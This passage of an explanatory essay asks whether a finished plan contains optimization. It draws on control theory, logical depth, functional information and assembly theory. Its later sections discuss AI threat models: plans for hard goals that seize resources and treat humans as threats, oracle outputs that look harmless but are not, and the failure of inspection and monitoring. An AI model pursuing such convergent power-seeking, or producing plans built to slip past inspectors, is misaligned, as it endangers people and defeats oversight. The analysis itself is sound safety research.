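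- *Duality* is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides cleanly. A growing tree does not, because no one part of the tree makes the rest grow.
- *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot carry the vase somewhere else. No comparably small change makes a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

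### A plan with and without its executor

Suppose the clinic's best plan is lying in a drawer. If somebody changes "northern road" to "southern road", nothing changes it back, so by Flint's definition the plan isn't optimizing anything, although it scores 10 bits on the improbability measure.

A driver who wants the medicine to arrive can follow the plan and still adapt when something goes wrong. If a rockslide closes the road, the driver finds another route, and if the cooler fails, the driver buys ice. The driver, the truck, the plan and the medicine together form an optimizing system. If a machine instead carries out the listed steps and ignores everything else, the rockslide ends the trip. The plan's text is the same in both cases, so the extra robustness comes entirely from the driver.

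The plan still matters, because it determines where the driver goes. If the plan listed a different address, the driver would overcome the same kinds of obstacles to reach a different town. In Flint's terms, the system is highly retargetable, and changing the plan is the easiest way to retarget it. Somebody could misuse a competent delivery crew by handing them a different plan.

Flint's definition also leaves out much of what makes a plan good. If the target is that some usable medicine reaches the clinic, a resourceful driver may reach it just as reliably with the plan ranked 500th as with the best one. The best plan might deliver three times as many doses without making the system any more robust.

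### The definition by internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by the algorithm it runs. An optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Under this definition, producing good results is not enough to make something an optimizer. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which has been optimized but is not an optimizer because it does no such search.

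Like the cap, a written plan can be called highly optimized if somebody searched for it, but it isn't an optimizer. This claim is weaker than saying that a plan contains no optimization at all, because it leaves open how much optimization went into making the plan.

The definitions by self-correction and by internal search agree about plans on paper but not about everything else.

| System | Corrects for disturbances? | Searches with an explicit objective? |
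|---|---|---|
| Capped bottle | No | No |
| Ball in a valley | Weakly | No |
| Tree | Yes | No |
| Square-root program | Yes | Yes |
| Face-recognition network | No | Usually not |
| Plan on paper | No | No |
| Plan with a resourceful driver | Yes | Yes, in the driver's head |

A definition based on internal search is closer to what Filan wanted, because in principle someone could inspect a program and find the search. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that this would be hard in practice. Researchers understand little of what happens inside neural networks, and "optimizer" has no general and precise definition to check against. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define".

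#### When the search happened in training

Suppose a company trains a network on a million past requests, each paired with the plan that turned out best. When the clinic sends a new request, the network produces a plan immediately, without comparing alternatives. The network is not an optimizer under the internal-search definition, but its plan may be the same one that a search through all 1,024 plans would return.

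*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, names these two ways of getting an answer. *Direct* optimization works out each answer from scratch by comparing options, as a chess program does when it searches a tree of moves. *Amortized* optimization learns from many solved examples a function that maps a problem straight to a solution. Accountants amortize a large expense by spreading it over many years, and amortized optimization similarly spreads the computation used in training over many answers, each of which takes little further computation.

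Hubinger and colleagues had already described how the same selection can happen in either place. In their model, training supplies P bits of optimization. The system must handle N kinds of task, each of which needs completely different behavior. Training can use all its bits to tune the system for those tasks, which gives each task P/N bits. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search routine that contributes x bits to whatever task comes up, so that each task receives

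(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, let P be 1,000 and suppose that building a routine worth 20 bits uses 400 of it. With 10 kinds of task, tuning alone gives each task 100 bits, while the system with the routine gets 600/10 + 20 = 80. With 100 kinds of task, tuning alone gives 10 bits, while the system with the routine gets 600/100 + 20 = 26. The routine gives a net gain once there are more than 400/20 = 20 kinds of task. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it explains why varied work favors systems that do their own searching.

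Whether selection happens during training or while the system is answering matters to anyone who measures a plan's optimization by examining the system that wrote it. If they count only the options the system compares while answering, they will find none in an amortized system, even if its training involved a great deal of selection.

According to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, direct and amortized optimizers also carry different risks. With more computing time, a direct optimizer can search deeper and find plans unlike any it has produced before. An amortized optimizer generalizes from its examples, and more computing power mostly helps it model them more accurately. If the examples contain nothing dangerous, the main worry is that it will generalize badly.

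Many systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo used trained networks to pick out promising moves and then searched among them. People act from habit in familiar situations and plan deliberately in new ones. A language model can do a simple kind of planning when it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, though it may look purely amortized when it answers in a single pass. According to the essay, powerful search within a single pass is probably difficult because the number of computing steps is fixed. A critic replied that nobody knows what structure such a search needs, and that a network able to imitate goal-directed people may already do something close to it.

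### What a plan can achieve without looking

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems, distinguishes *open-loop* control, which ignores the state of the system, from *closed-loop* control, which responds to it. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved that there is a limit to how much closed-loop control can outperform open-loop control.

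They measure success by how much uncertainty, or entropy, a controller removes. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has 0.

Suppose a switch in another room is equally likely to be on or off, and a person who can flip it or leave it alone wants to end up knowing its position. Always flipping it turns "on" into "off" and "off" into "on", so the chances are still even. Leaving it alone changes nothing, and flipping it at random doesn't help, so a plan made without looking removes 0 bits of uncertainty. If the person looks first and flips the switch only if it is on, it always ends up off, which removes 1 bit.

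For a single step, the general rule is

fall in entropy ≤ B + I.

B is the largest fall in uncertainty that any open-loop action could achieve from any starting distribution. I is the *mutual information* between the starting state and the action taken, which is the number of bits that can be learned about the state from the action. For the switch, B is 0 and I is 1. Each bit of information gathered therefore lets uncertainty fall by at most one bit more than the limit for blind action. If the person misreads the switch one time in ten, looking provides only 0.53 bits, and the uncertainty falls by the same amount.

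An open-loop plan works well when some action leads to the same result from any starting point. If the switch had a reset button that always turned it off, a blind plan to press the button would remove the whole bit. Similarly, the clinic might pack the medicine in so much ice that it stays cold on every possible route, so no one would need to read a thermometer.

Touchette and Lloyd's proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* shows where the limit comes from. They sort all the cases by which action the controller takes. Within one group, such as the cases where the person flips the switch, the controller does the same as a blind plan to flip it, except that there are fewer possible starting states. So the action itself can remove at most B bits within each group. The rest of the improvement comes from sorting the cases, which contributes I bits.

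#### One bit can be worth more than one bit

The theorem does not compare a sighted controller with the best blind plan *in the same situation*. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, warns against that reading with the example of a machine that holds a secret string of five binary digits. If a player enters the right string, the machine resets to 00000. Otherwise, it jumps at random to one of the other 31 strings.

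Suppose the player has narrowed the secret down to two equally likely strings, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the player looks at one digit that differs between them, the uncertainty falls to 0. A player who can't look has to guess. Half the time the guess is wrong and the machine scrambles itself, so the uncertainty rises to about 3.5 bits. Observing a single bit therefore leaves the first player with about 3.5 bits less uncertainty than the second.

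This doesn't violate the theorem, because B covers every starting distribution, including one where the secret is already certain. A blind player starting there could enter the secret and keep the uncertainty at 0. B is therefore 0, and the sighted player's 1-bit reduction in uncertainty equals the limit. In a fragile situation, though, a plan that goes slightly wrong can do much worse than one with a single check.

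The theorem also gives a minimum for how much a successful controller must have known. In a gentler version of the game, a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, and B is 1 bit. A player who sees four of the five digits can reduce the uncertainty from 5 bits to 2.83. This reduction of 2.17 bits exceeds B by 1.17, so an observer can conclude that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information. The player actually had 4 bits, so the minimum can be far below the true figure. A player can also have full information and achieve nothing, by seeing the whole string and entering its exact opposite.

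#### What this means for written plans

The theorem gives only limited support to the view that a finished plan contains no optimization. A controller is blind when its action is independent of the starting state, but a plan can depend on that state even if nobody observes anything later. If the planner looks at the switch and then writes "flip it", the note carries 1 bit of information about the switch. Someone can follow the note with closed eyes and still remove the whole bit of uncertainty. A plan can store the results of earlier observations, and it remains useful as long as they stay true.

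A fixed plan can't respond to anything that happens after the planner finishes writing it. Touchette and Lloyd give this as the usual reason why open-loop control fails in a noisy world. The clinic's planner may know Monday's weather and road conditions, but not about Tuesday's rockslide. Adding "if the road is closed, go back and take the valley route" helps, but then somebody has to look at the road, and the plan is no longer open-loop.

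The limit is much less informative for plans with many steps, and *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the multi-step version as very weak. Adding up the information gathered at each step gives a limit that some strategies exceed, because the sum leaves out the connection between earlier measurements and later actions. For example, a driver might notice at breakfast that the bridge is icy and use that fact only at the last turn.

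A plan can also reduce uncertainty about the outcome and still lead to a bad one, for example by reliably dropping the medicine into a river.

### Objections

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but gives no threshold. The universe is drifting toward a uniform gas, and most of its possible configurations are already close to that state, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. Flint concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one. Instead of setting a threshold, one could express the difference in size in bits. But this is the same calculation as the improbability measure with the basin as the baseline, and it again requires deciding how to weight the configurations.

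Many people balk at calling a ball in a valley an optimizer. Flint counts it as a weak one and describes a continuous range of stronger ones. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over. A review of *The ground of optimization* objected that Flint's concept of optimization is just what mathematicians call an attractor, and that it misses what makes AI dangerous. The reviewer argues that an agent also *learns*, so it can steer toward its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If danger came from self-correction alone, the study of AI risk would also have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies.

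The most serious objection for anyone who relies on written plans is that a plan can include instructions for building a self-correcting system. It might describe a factory that repairs its own machines, or a company that pays its staff to get around any obstacle. (A plan to run a program that nobody understands raises related problems.) The written plan would not correct anything itself, but soon after people followed it, the world would contain a system that did. Flint allows for this, writing that people can tip the world into a basin and then let go.

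A defender can reply that the definition should be applied to the plan together with its readers, as it would be to a seed together with its soil. This keeps the definition consistent, but it makes calling the plan inert much less reassuring. Whether the larger system optimizes depends on who has the plan and what they are willing to do, and a developer deciding whether to release it may know neither. Classifying the plan by itself as inert is still correct, but that classification doesn't distinguish a plan for the self-repairing factory from a soup recipe.

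### Formal definitions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of optimization. *Defining optimization*, a reference page from the research group Dovetail, reports that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it. It still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case, along with systems that eventually wander through all their possible states, since these can move toward a target for a while and then drift away. Like Altair, Dovetail counts a ball rolling into a valley as optimizing. A forum reply to *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* treats being an optimizer as a matter of degree. AlphaGo plays to win from any position, while a language model trained only to predict text will do radically different things if the user changes the prompt.

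*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, published in December 2025, starts from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy cannot fall. An agent that makes one part of the world more orderly must therefore increase entropy elsewhere, for instance by releasing waste heat into its surroundings. The essay classifies the ways an agent can do this. Like Flint's definition, its analysis applies only to a physical process, in this case an agent at work.

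Other researchers are trying to extend Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. *Proof Explained* lists several open problems, including finding versions for expected utility and for tasks that require memory, and finding a way to tell whether a controller understands how its surroundings work or only knows their current state.

The theorem doesn't account for goals. A 2026 result addresses this by using KL divergence to measure how close the outcome comes to a chosen target distribution. Its motivating example is a person who must go out suitably dressed when there is a 50% chance of rain. Without information about the weather, the person can be right only half the time, so someone who is right 99% of the time must know something about it. The original theorem can't establish this, because a person can remove all uncertainty about the result without any information, by always staying at home and so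 always failing. The new version can establish it, though a correction term weakens the bound.

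## The view that a finished object records the work behind it

A geologist who finds a fossil can be confident that a long history of evolution came before it, even though the fossil itself doesn't search for anything or correct for disturbances. Physicists, chemists and biologists have tried to make this kind of inference exact. They want a number that depends only on the object and measures how much computation, selection or construction went into it. If such a measure works for molecules, it might also work for a written plan.

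### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure called *logical depth* in 1988. Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* describes a deep object as one that contains internal evidence of a long computation. He wanted the measure to cover inert things, since a book or a dead body still seems complex.

The definition starts with a monkey typing random binary digits into a computer, which runs whatever program results. A particular program of n digits has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so a short program is much more likely than a long one. A string is deep if, among the programs that print it and then stop, nearly all of the combined probability belongs to those that run for a long time. Bennett calls the string "t deep with b bits confidence" if the programs that finish within t steps supply less than 1/2ᵇ of that combined probability.

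Suppose the shortest program for a string has 5,000 digits and runs for a year, while the shortest fast program has 5,020 digits. The fast program is 2²⁰, or about a million, times less likely than the slow one. If no other fast program comes close, an observer can reject with about 20 bits of confidence the idea that the string arose quickly. This is like rejecting the idea that a coin is fair after it lands tails twenty times in a row. A string's depth is therefore roughly the running time of a near-shortest program.

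| String of a million digits | Likeliest way to produce it | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | A short program that prints 0 a million times | Shallow |
| Coin flips | A long program that contains the string and prints it | Shallow |
| The second million digits of pi | A short program that computes pi and discards the first million digits | Possibly deep |

The coin flips need the longest description of the three, but printing them takes little computation. Bennett concludes that the length of the shortest description measures randomness, not organization. The zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. The digits of pi look random but come from a short program that does a lot of calculation. They are only "possibly" deep because nobody has ruled out a short program that produces them quickly.

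Depth differs from age. The isotopes in an old rock show that it solidified long ago, but the rock is shallow if a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly. Conversely, a clerk can copy a deep text in a minute, and the copy is as deep as the original. Bennett proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. A deep text is therefore evidence that a long computation took place somewhere, although the person who hands it over may have done none of it.

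The clinic's plan is too short for any of this to apply. It consists of ten binary digits, and a program that just prints them is about as short as any program that could produce them. Bennett told a questioner that depth becomes reasonably robust only for strings longer than a few thousand digits, because for shorter ones the result depends too much on the choice of computer. The same problem would arise if an engineer spent a year choosing among four bridge designs, since the choice can be written in two binary digits however long it took.

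Longer plans can have the same problem. A program that finds a delivery plan by searching has to contain the search procedure and a description of the task, including the map, the prices and the weather forecast. If all this takes up more space than the plan, the plan more likely came from a program that just prints it, and it counts as shallow however hard the search was.

Depth can also come from sources other than planning. Bennett held up a beer-can pull-tab he had found outside his hotel and argued that such an object was very implausible except as a by-product of something like evolution. So its presence probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. When asked how the pull-tab compared with the Alhambra, he answered that the palace was deeper, "but maybe not much". By the same reasoning, a shopping list in English owes most of its depth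 to the history behind the language, so a careful plan and a careless one in the same language might differ very little in depth.

### Functional information

In 2003 the biochemist Jack Szostak proposed measuring molecules by how rare their abilities are. Robert Hazen, a mineralogist, developed the idea with Szostak and others in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). They choose a function, such as binding to a certain chemical, and find the fraction F of all possible configurations that perform it at least as well as the object in question. The object's *functional information* is

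I = −log₂ F.

Since −log₂ F equals log₂(1/F), this is Yudkowsky's improbability measure with every configuration equally likely and with performance as the preference ordering.

Hazen's group illustrates the formula with a ten-letter message reporting a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. "FIREONMAIN" would bring the fire department, and so might a misspelled version. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possible strings would work. That gives log₂(26¹⁰/1,000), or about 37 bits (the paper gives 36).

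A longer message doesn't necessarily score more bits. Suppose the fire department responds to any 22-letter message that begins with one of those 1,000 strings, whatever the other twelve letters are. The share of messages that work is then at least as large as before, so a perfectly worded 22-letter message that gets the same response scores at most 37 bits. An elaborate solution scores no higher than a simple one that works equally well, so a hundred-page plan for an easy job can score close to zero.

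The group also tested programs in Avida, a simulated world populated by small computer programs. They generated up to ten million random programs at a time, each a list of 100 to 500 instructions, and recorded which ones could do arithmetic or logic. Of the programs about a hundred instructions long, roughly one in a thousand could perform at least one operation, which corresponds to about 10 bits. No program with four or fewer instructions could do anything useful.

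Hazen's group then counted how many times each program performed a particular operation. In repeated experiments with programs of 300 instructions, the number of programs dropped abruptly beyond 48 repetitions and again beyond 58. The group suggests that the programs fall into several families of solutions, each with its own maximum. Exceeding a maximum means switching to a rarer family, so a small improvement can require many bits. When the "function" was the number of 1s in a random string of 100 digits, the curve was smooth.

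### Rarity in the laboratory

Researchers can estimate the fraction F for real molecules by making a very large number of random ones and testing them together. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made about six trillion random proteins, each a chain of 80 amino acids, and looked for ones that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They attached each protein to the messenger RNA that encodes it, so catching a protein also gave them the instructions for making it.

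Brem (2001) describes the selection in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*. Keefe and Szostak passed the library over a column containing ATP, kept and copied what stuck, and repeated the procedure. After eight rounds, 6.2% of the library bound to the column, and further rounds with added mutations raised this to 34%. They found four new ATP-binding proteins, which appeared unrelated to one another and to any known biological protein.

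They estimated that about one random protein in 10¹¹ can bind ATP, which is about 37 bits. The exact figure is uncertain. Four proteins out of six trillion would suggest about 40 bits if the procedure had lost no binders. Brem also notes that the early binders seem to have used their attached RNA to hold the ATP, so proteins that can bind it unaided may be rarer. But even a tenfold error in the fraction would change the answer by only 3.3 bits.

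If one protein in 10¹¹ binds, the starting library would have contained about 60 binders before anyone tested it. Each already had 37 bits of functional information, although it had arisen by chance and nobody had selected it. The experiment changed which proteins the researchers ended up with, but not any protein's score. In this case, at least, the score measures what a protein can do rather than how it was produced.

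#### What a better molecule costs

*Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures* (Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues, 2004) compares eleven RNA molecules that bind GTP, a chemical relative of ATP, to measure how rarity changes with quality. For each molecule, the researchers selected variants that still bound GTP and used them to estimate how much of the sequence had to stay fixed.

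A structure that could bind ten times more tightly needed about 10 more bits. Each position in an RNA strand holds one of four chemical letters and can carry 2 bits, so 10 bits is equivalent to fixing five more positions. This makes the structure about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences. If the trend continues, binding a hundred times more tightly requires 20 more bits and makes the structure a million times rarer. Carothers and colleagues saw a similar relationship in a pair of RNA molecules that speed up a chemical reaction, and in 2008 *RNACompress* reported consistent results for the eleven binders using another measure of complexity.

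The extra bits improved only some properties of the molecules. Carothers and Szostak (2006) report in *In Vitro Selection of Functional Oligonucleotides and the Origins of Biochemical Activity* that the tighter binders had more stable folds, but made no better contact with GTP and were no more selective for GTP over similar chemicals. The experimenters had selected for tight binding.

The molecules came from a library of 500 trillion sequences. Half were completely random. In the other half, the researchers built a stable hairpin into the middle of every strand and left 26 random letters on each side. Seven of the eleven binders came from the half with the hairpin, including six of the seven tightest. Carothers and Szostak estimate that the hairpin made a good binder 250 to 1,000 times more likely, or 8 to 10 bits. They describe those bits as "pre-paid", and whether they count toward a molecule's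 score depends on the choice of baseline.

Several of the binders were so intricate that the library was very unlikely to contain them. Carothers and Szostak's explanation is that a great many different intricate structures can do the job, so a few will probably turn up even though any particular one is unlikely to. It is similarly easy to overestimate the optimization in a plan by counting only the scheme it happens to use. Suppose that scheme occurs once in a trillion random plans, which suggests 40 bits. If a million other schemes are equally rare and work just as well, the figure for the function is about 20 bits.

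### The assembly index

Measuring functional information requires naming a function, but scientists looking for life on other planets don't know what alien molecules would be for. Assembly theory, which the chemist Lee Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues have developed, instead counts the steps needed to build an object. *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021) defines an object's *assembly index* as the smallest number of joins needed to build it from basic parts, when any piece already built can be reused.

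Words can serve as an example, with letters as the basic parts. BANANA takes four joins:

1. N + A = NA
2. NA + NA = NANA
3. B + A = BA
4. BA + NANA = BANANA

PLANET also has six letters, but it takes five joins because nothing in it repeats. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, and two pieces join by sharing an atom. A straight chain of nine carbon atoms has eight identical bonds and needs only three joins, since each join can double the number of bonds.

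A long random string also has a high index, because it contains few repeats worth reusing. Assembly theory therefore also considers the *copy number*, the number of identical copies in a sample. Chance might produce a single complicated molecule, but it seldom produces ten thousand identical ones. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues based a general theory of selection on these two measures. As *The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026) summarizes it, objects with both a high index and a high copy number require selection, because undirected physics cannot produce them.

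Marshall and colleagues modeled molecules forming through random joins to find out how high an index must be to make chance an unlikely explanation. The number of possible products grows at every step, so the chance of reaching any particular one falls quickly. They generated three million versions of the model and found that a molecule with an index between 15 and 20 would form by chance about once in 10²³ tries, which is equivalent to about 76 bits. That is roughly one molecule in a mole, the chemist's standard amount, and far too little for any instrument to detect. For an index of 30, like that of the cancer drug Taxol, the chance was between one in 10³⁵ and one in 10⁶⁰. Other researchers took an index of 15 as the proposed threshold for a sign of life.

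The group also looked for a way to measure the index without knowing a molecule's structure. They broke up more than a hundred known molecules in a mass spectrometer, which sorts fragments by mass, and counted the peaks in each molecule's spectrum. The number of peaks had a correlation of 0.89 with the calculated index.

#### The critics

In 2024 Hazen and colleagues tested the threshold on clusters of atoms that form in water without life and then become parts of mineral crystals. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* reports indices from 2 for the simplest to 21 for the most complex, which occur in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite, so an index of 15 or more is not an unambiguous sign of life. Marshall and colleagues' odds apply to a process that joins parts more or less at random, and chemical attraction can make a particular sequence of joins much more likely.

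Supporters have kept their central claim, repeated in *Assembly Spaces* (2026), that a high index together with a high copy number cannot arise without life. The paper defines the index relative to a material's physical constraints, which would allow minerals to have their own threshold. But if every material needs its own threshold, researchers have to set it by comparing known living and nonliving samples, and they have none for alien chemistry. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use machine learning to estimate the index from raw data, and say that careful calibration would make the estimates more reliable. Their work helps with measuring the index but doesn't resolve the doubts that minerals raise about what a high index means.

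The computer scientist Hector Zenil and his collaborators raise a more basic objection, arguing that the index is a form of data compression under another name. A common way to compress a file is to replace each repeated passage with a pointer to where it first occurred, much as reusing NA saves a join in BANANA. Their critiques include *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, 2024) and several others listed in *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026). One from 2024 says in its title that the theory "does not explain selection or evolution", and one from 2026 calls the theory redundant given common statistical algorithms.

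The resemblance is real, and supporters use it. *Assembly Spaces* estimates the index with algorithms for formal grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings out of reusable parts. Estimates are useful because the exact index is hard to compute. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) reports a conjecture that the problem is NP-complete, which would place it among problems with no known efficient general method. The paper also faults an earlier attempt to prove the conjecture. If the critics are right, a high index shows mainly that an object has little repetition, and most of the evidence for selection has to come from the copy number.

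That would leave very little evidence for judging plans. Anyone can copy a page of random letters a million times with almost no effort, and the page would then have a high index and a high copy number. An observer could conclude that somebody had copied it, but not that it was a good plan or even a plan.

### What the object leaves open

Even a reliable sign of selection would not show what did the selecting. *Investigating and Quantifying Molecular Complexity Using Assembly Theory and Spectroscopy* counts pharmaceutical products as signs of life, or more precisely of technology, because many would not exist without people. A molecule with a high assembly index could therefore come from a yew tree, which evolved to make Taxol, or from a team of chemists.

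William Dembski, a mathematician who advocates intelligent design, argued that an event must be explained by design if it fits a pattern that someone could have described independently and its probability by chance is below one in 10¹⁵⁰ (about 500 bits). The biologist Wesley Elsberry and the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit objected that Dembski often calculated this probability as if every arrangement were equally likely. Natural selection keeps small improvements and builds on them, rather than drawing organisms at random from all possible arrangements.

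Keeping small improvements can make an unlikely result much easier to reach. Only one string of 500 binary digits is all 1s, so a random draw would produce it about once in 10¹⁵⁰ tries. A process that starts with a random string, repeatedly picks one digit at random, and changes it only if it is a 0 reaches the same string after about 3,000 picks on average. It succeeds without foresight because each correct digit is an improvement it can keep. The same method would not help with the combination lock described earlier, where a near miss looks the same as any other wrong combination and there are no improvements to keep.

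*Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* comes close to the same mistake when it concludes that functional information quantifies the probability that a function "will emerge". This is true of random draws, but the paper notes that evolving organisms explore only some of the possible genomes, depending on their environment and on which changes are beneficial.

Bennett's measure is less exposed to this problem because it compares an object with everything that short, fast programs can produce, and the rule for turning 0s into 1s is such a program. The measure supports a more modest conclusion, that the object's history was long, whether or not anyone intended the result.

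No general method can calculate logical depth. A string that looks like coin flips might be the output of a short program that runs for a very long time, and no method can predict for every program whether it will ever stop. Someone who knows how an object was produced can still set a probable upper limit on its depth. If a planner started from shallow data and ran for one minute, its plan is unlikely to be much deeper than a minute's computation. Someone who has only the plan can't make this inference.

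Bennett also showed that dividing an object can make its depth disappear. If someone compares a deep string with an equally long string of coin flips, they can write a third string with a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The third string, taken alone, is as random as the coin flips, so it and the coin-flip string are almost certainly both shallow. Anyone who has these two strings can quickly recover the deep one, but an inspector who has only one of them sees noise. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that someone can hide a purpose in a program so well that no efficient inspection will find it.

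### Naming a plan's function

Of these measures, functional information is the easiest to apply to a plan, but someone has to name the function first. The clinic's best plan has 10 bits for delivering medicine. If it uses the ambulance, it also has 2 bits for taking the ambulance off duty, since 256 of the 1,024 plans do that. Suppose only four of the plans send a driver past a certain warehouse just as its guards change shifts. If the best plan is one of them, it also has 8 bits for that function, but nobody will count those bits unless they think of the warehouse first.

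Choosing the function after studying the plan creates the opposite problem. Suppose an inspector has a list of 1,000 suspicious things a plan might do, each of which is done by one plan in 1,000. A random plan will do one of them on average, so the inspector's search through the list accounts for all 10 bits of selection that a match seems to show. The inspector can avoid this by choosing the function beforehand, or by subtracting log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits, for the length of the list.

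The inspector also needs to know how well the alternatives would have performed. Hazen's group could test ten million Avida programs because a computer runs each one quickly and safely. Even with a sample that large, they could directly measure rarity only up to about 23 bits, because anything rarer would probably not appear. To test a written plan, someone has to carry it out or trust a forecast of its effects, and then do the same for the plans nobody chose.

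## Whether hard goals make plans dangerous whoever finds them

An inspector may know that a plan would achieve its goal without being able to work out most of what it would do. For the clinic's delivery, knowing that the plan would work would be reassuring. Rob Bensinger, who wrote MIRI's 2023 essay on AI risk, argues that for a hard enough goal, it is a reason to expect disaster, whoever or whatever came up with the plan.

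### Bensinger's random plan

Bensinger's example of a hard goal is fast whole-brain emulation, which means simulating a human brain on a computer at high speed. In the example, someone draws a plan at random from everything that can be written in some formal language, with short plans more likely than long ones, and knows only that carrying it out would achieve fast emulation. Bensinger claims that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

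No agent with goals takes part in the draw. In effect, somebody keeps drawing plans, a perfect forecaster throws away the ones that would fail, and the button carries out the first one left. Bensinger gives these reasons to expect the worst from it:

1. Fast emulation is so hard that a successful plan usually has to produce a great deal of new knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
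2. A plan is likelier to succeed if it includes steps to control as many resources as possible and to eliminate potential threats. Such steps help with almost any goal, so researchers call them convergent instrumental strategies.
3. Human bodies, and the food, water, air and sunlight they need, are resources that a plan could put to other uses. People are also a potential threat, because they could build a rival AI that carries out a different plan.

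Bensinger concludes that the danger is "in the task itself", and says this of the vast majority of successful plans, not all of them.

The argument relies on how the mix of plans changes when someone keeps only the ones that work. Suppose that a million out of a billion plans try to seize control of everything within reach, and that 990 of that million would achieve fast emulation, compared with only ten of the other 999 million. Only one in a thousand of all the plans tries to seize control, but 990 of the 1,000 successful plans do. This happens even if the person selects only for success, because in this example trying to seize control makes a plan about 100,000 times more likely to work.

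Bensinger connects this imaginary draw to real AI by adding that machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilization of human geniuses. In a footnote, Bensinger concedes that neither comparison describes machine-learning systems particularly well. Bensinger thinks people find the argument counterintuitive because nearly every impressive plan they have seen came from another human, with similar values and habits of thought. AI developers are building general search processes, which need not share those values or habits. A system can also model people without being like them, just as a weather model isn't a cloud, so training it to imitate people doesn't solve the problem.

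### An oracle that only lists plans

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes a similar case about an AI that never acts. Raemon, a forum user, wrote it as a fictionalized version of a real conversation with Wentworth. It begins with a careful researcher who has trained a system to be honest and easy to understand. The researcher expects the trouble to come from a goal-seeking process hidden inside the system, but Wentworth replies that the trouble would exist even without such a process.

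Wentworth's version starts with a list of all possible plans to cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans near the top involve gathering resources and choosing actions for their consequences, because doing so is simple and effective. Most of them also gather resources in ways that conflict with human values. Specifying what people care about takes many more bits than specifying "do whatever gets results", so only a small share of the plans that work will respect human values by luck.

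If somebody asks an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer, it will give them one from near the top of the list. Wentworth therefore places the difficulty in the search for a good plan, not in an AI deciding to act. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about a similar distinction in their 2021 discussion. Ngo expected solving intellectual problems to be safer than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output affects the world, and that an intellectual problem becomes dangerous when solving it requires a powerful mind to think about subjects where harmful strategies are easy to find.

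#### Reading the plans first

Raemon sees two difficulties with the obvious safeguard of reading the oracle's plans and carrying out only the harmless ones. The reader may not be able to tell which plans are harmless, and may have to read an enormous number before reaching a good one. Wentworth thinks people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable, when the true proportion would be far smaller. Training the oracle to produce only reasonable-seeming plans might not help, since it could then produce harmful plans that seem reasonable.

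A commenter on the dialogue doubted that the rarity of good plans matters so much. Picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection if one in 100 is good and about 33 bits if one in ten billion is, and the commenter didn't consider the second a different kind of problem. A critic objected that if judging a plan takes ten hours, judging even a hundred million would take about 100,000 years.

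The commenter suggested training a neural network to imitate the human judge and using it to guide the search. The judge can also compare bad plans with each other instead of waiting for a good one. People have taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, by repeatedly saying which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. The critic replied that this works only when some failures are closer to success than others. Hash functions, which scramble data, are a counterexample, because anyone can check a proposed input but a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one. The same is true of the clinic's combination lock. Neither showed whether finding a safe plan would be more like teaching the backflip or opening the lock. The commenter guessed that real plans would require between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, which would be difficult but perhaps not impossible.

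Inspectors also make mistakes, and these matter more when safe plans are rare. Suppose an inspector approves every safe plan but also approves one in every 1,000 dangerous plans. Of the 1,000 successful plans in the emulation example, the inspector would approve all ten safe ones and, on average, 0.99 of the 990 dangerous ones. About 9% of the approved plans would be dangerous. If there were a million dangerous plans for every safe one, the same inspector would approve 1,000 dangerous plans for each safe one.

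A second, equally accurate inspector would reduce the 9% to about 0.01% if the plans each inspector misses are unrelated. If both miss exactly the same plans, the figure stays at 9%. Another commenter expected a result closer to the second case, because different checks on a complicated plan tend to fail together.

#### Plans that nobody can write out in full

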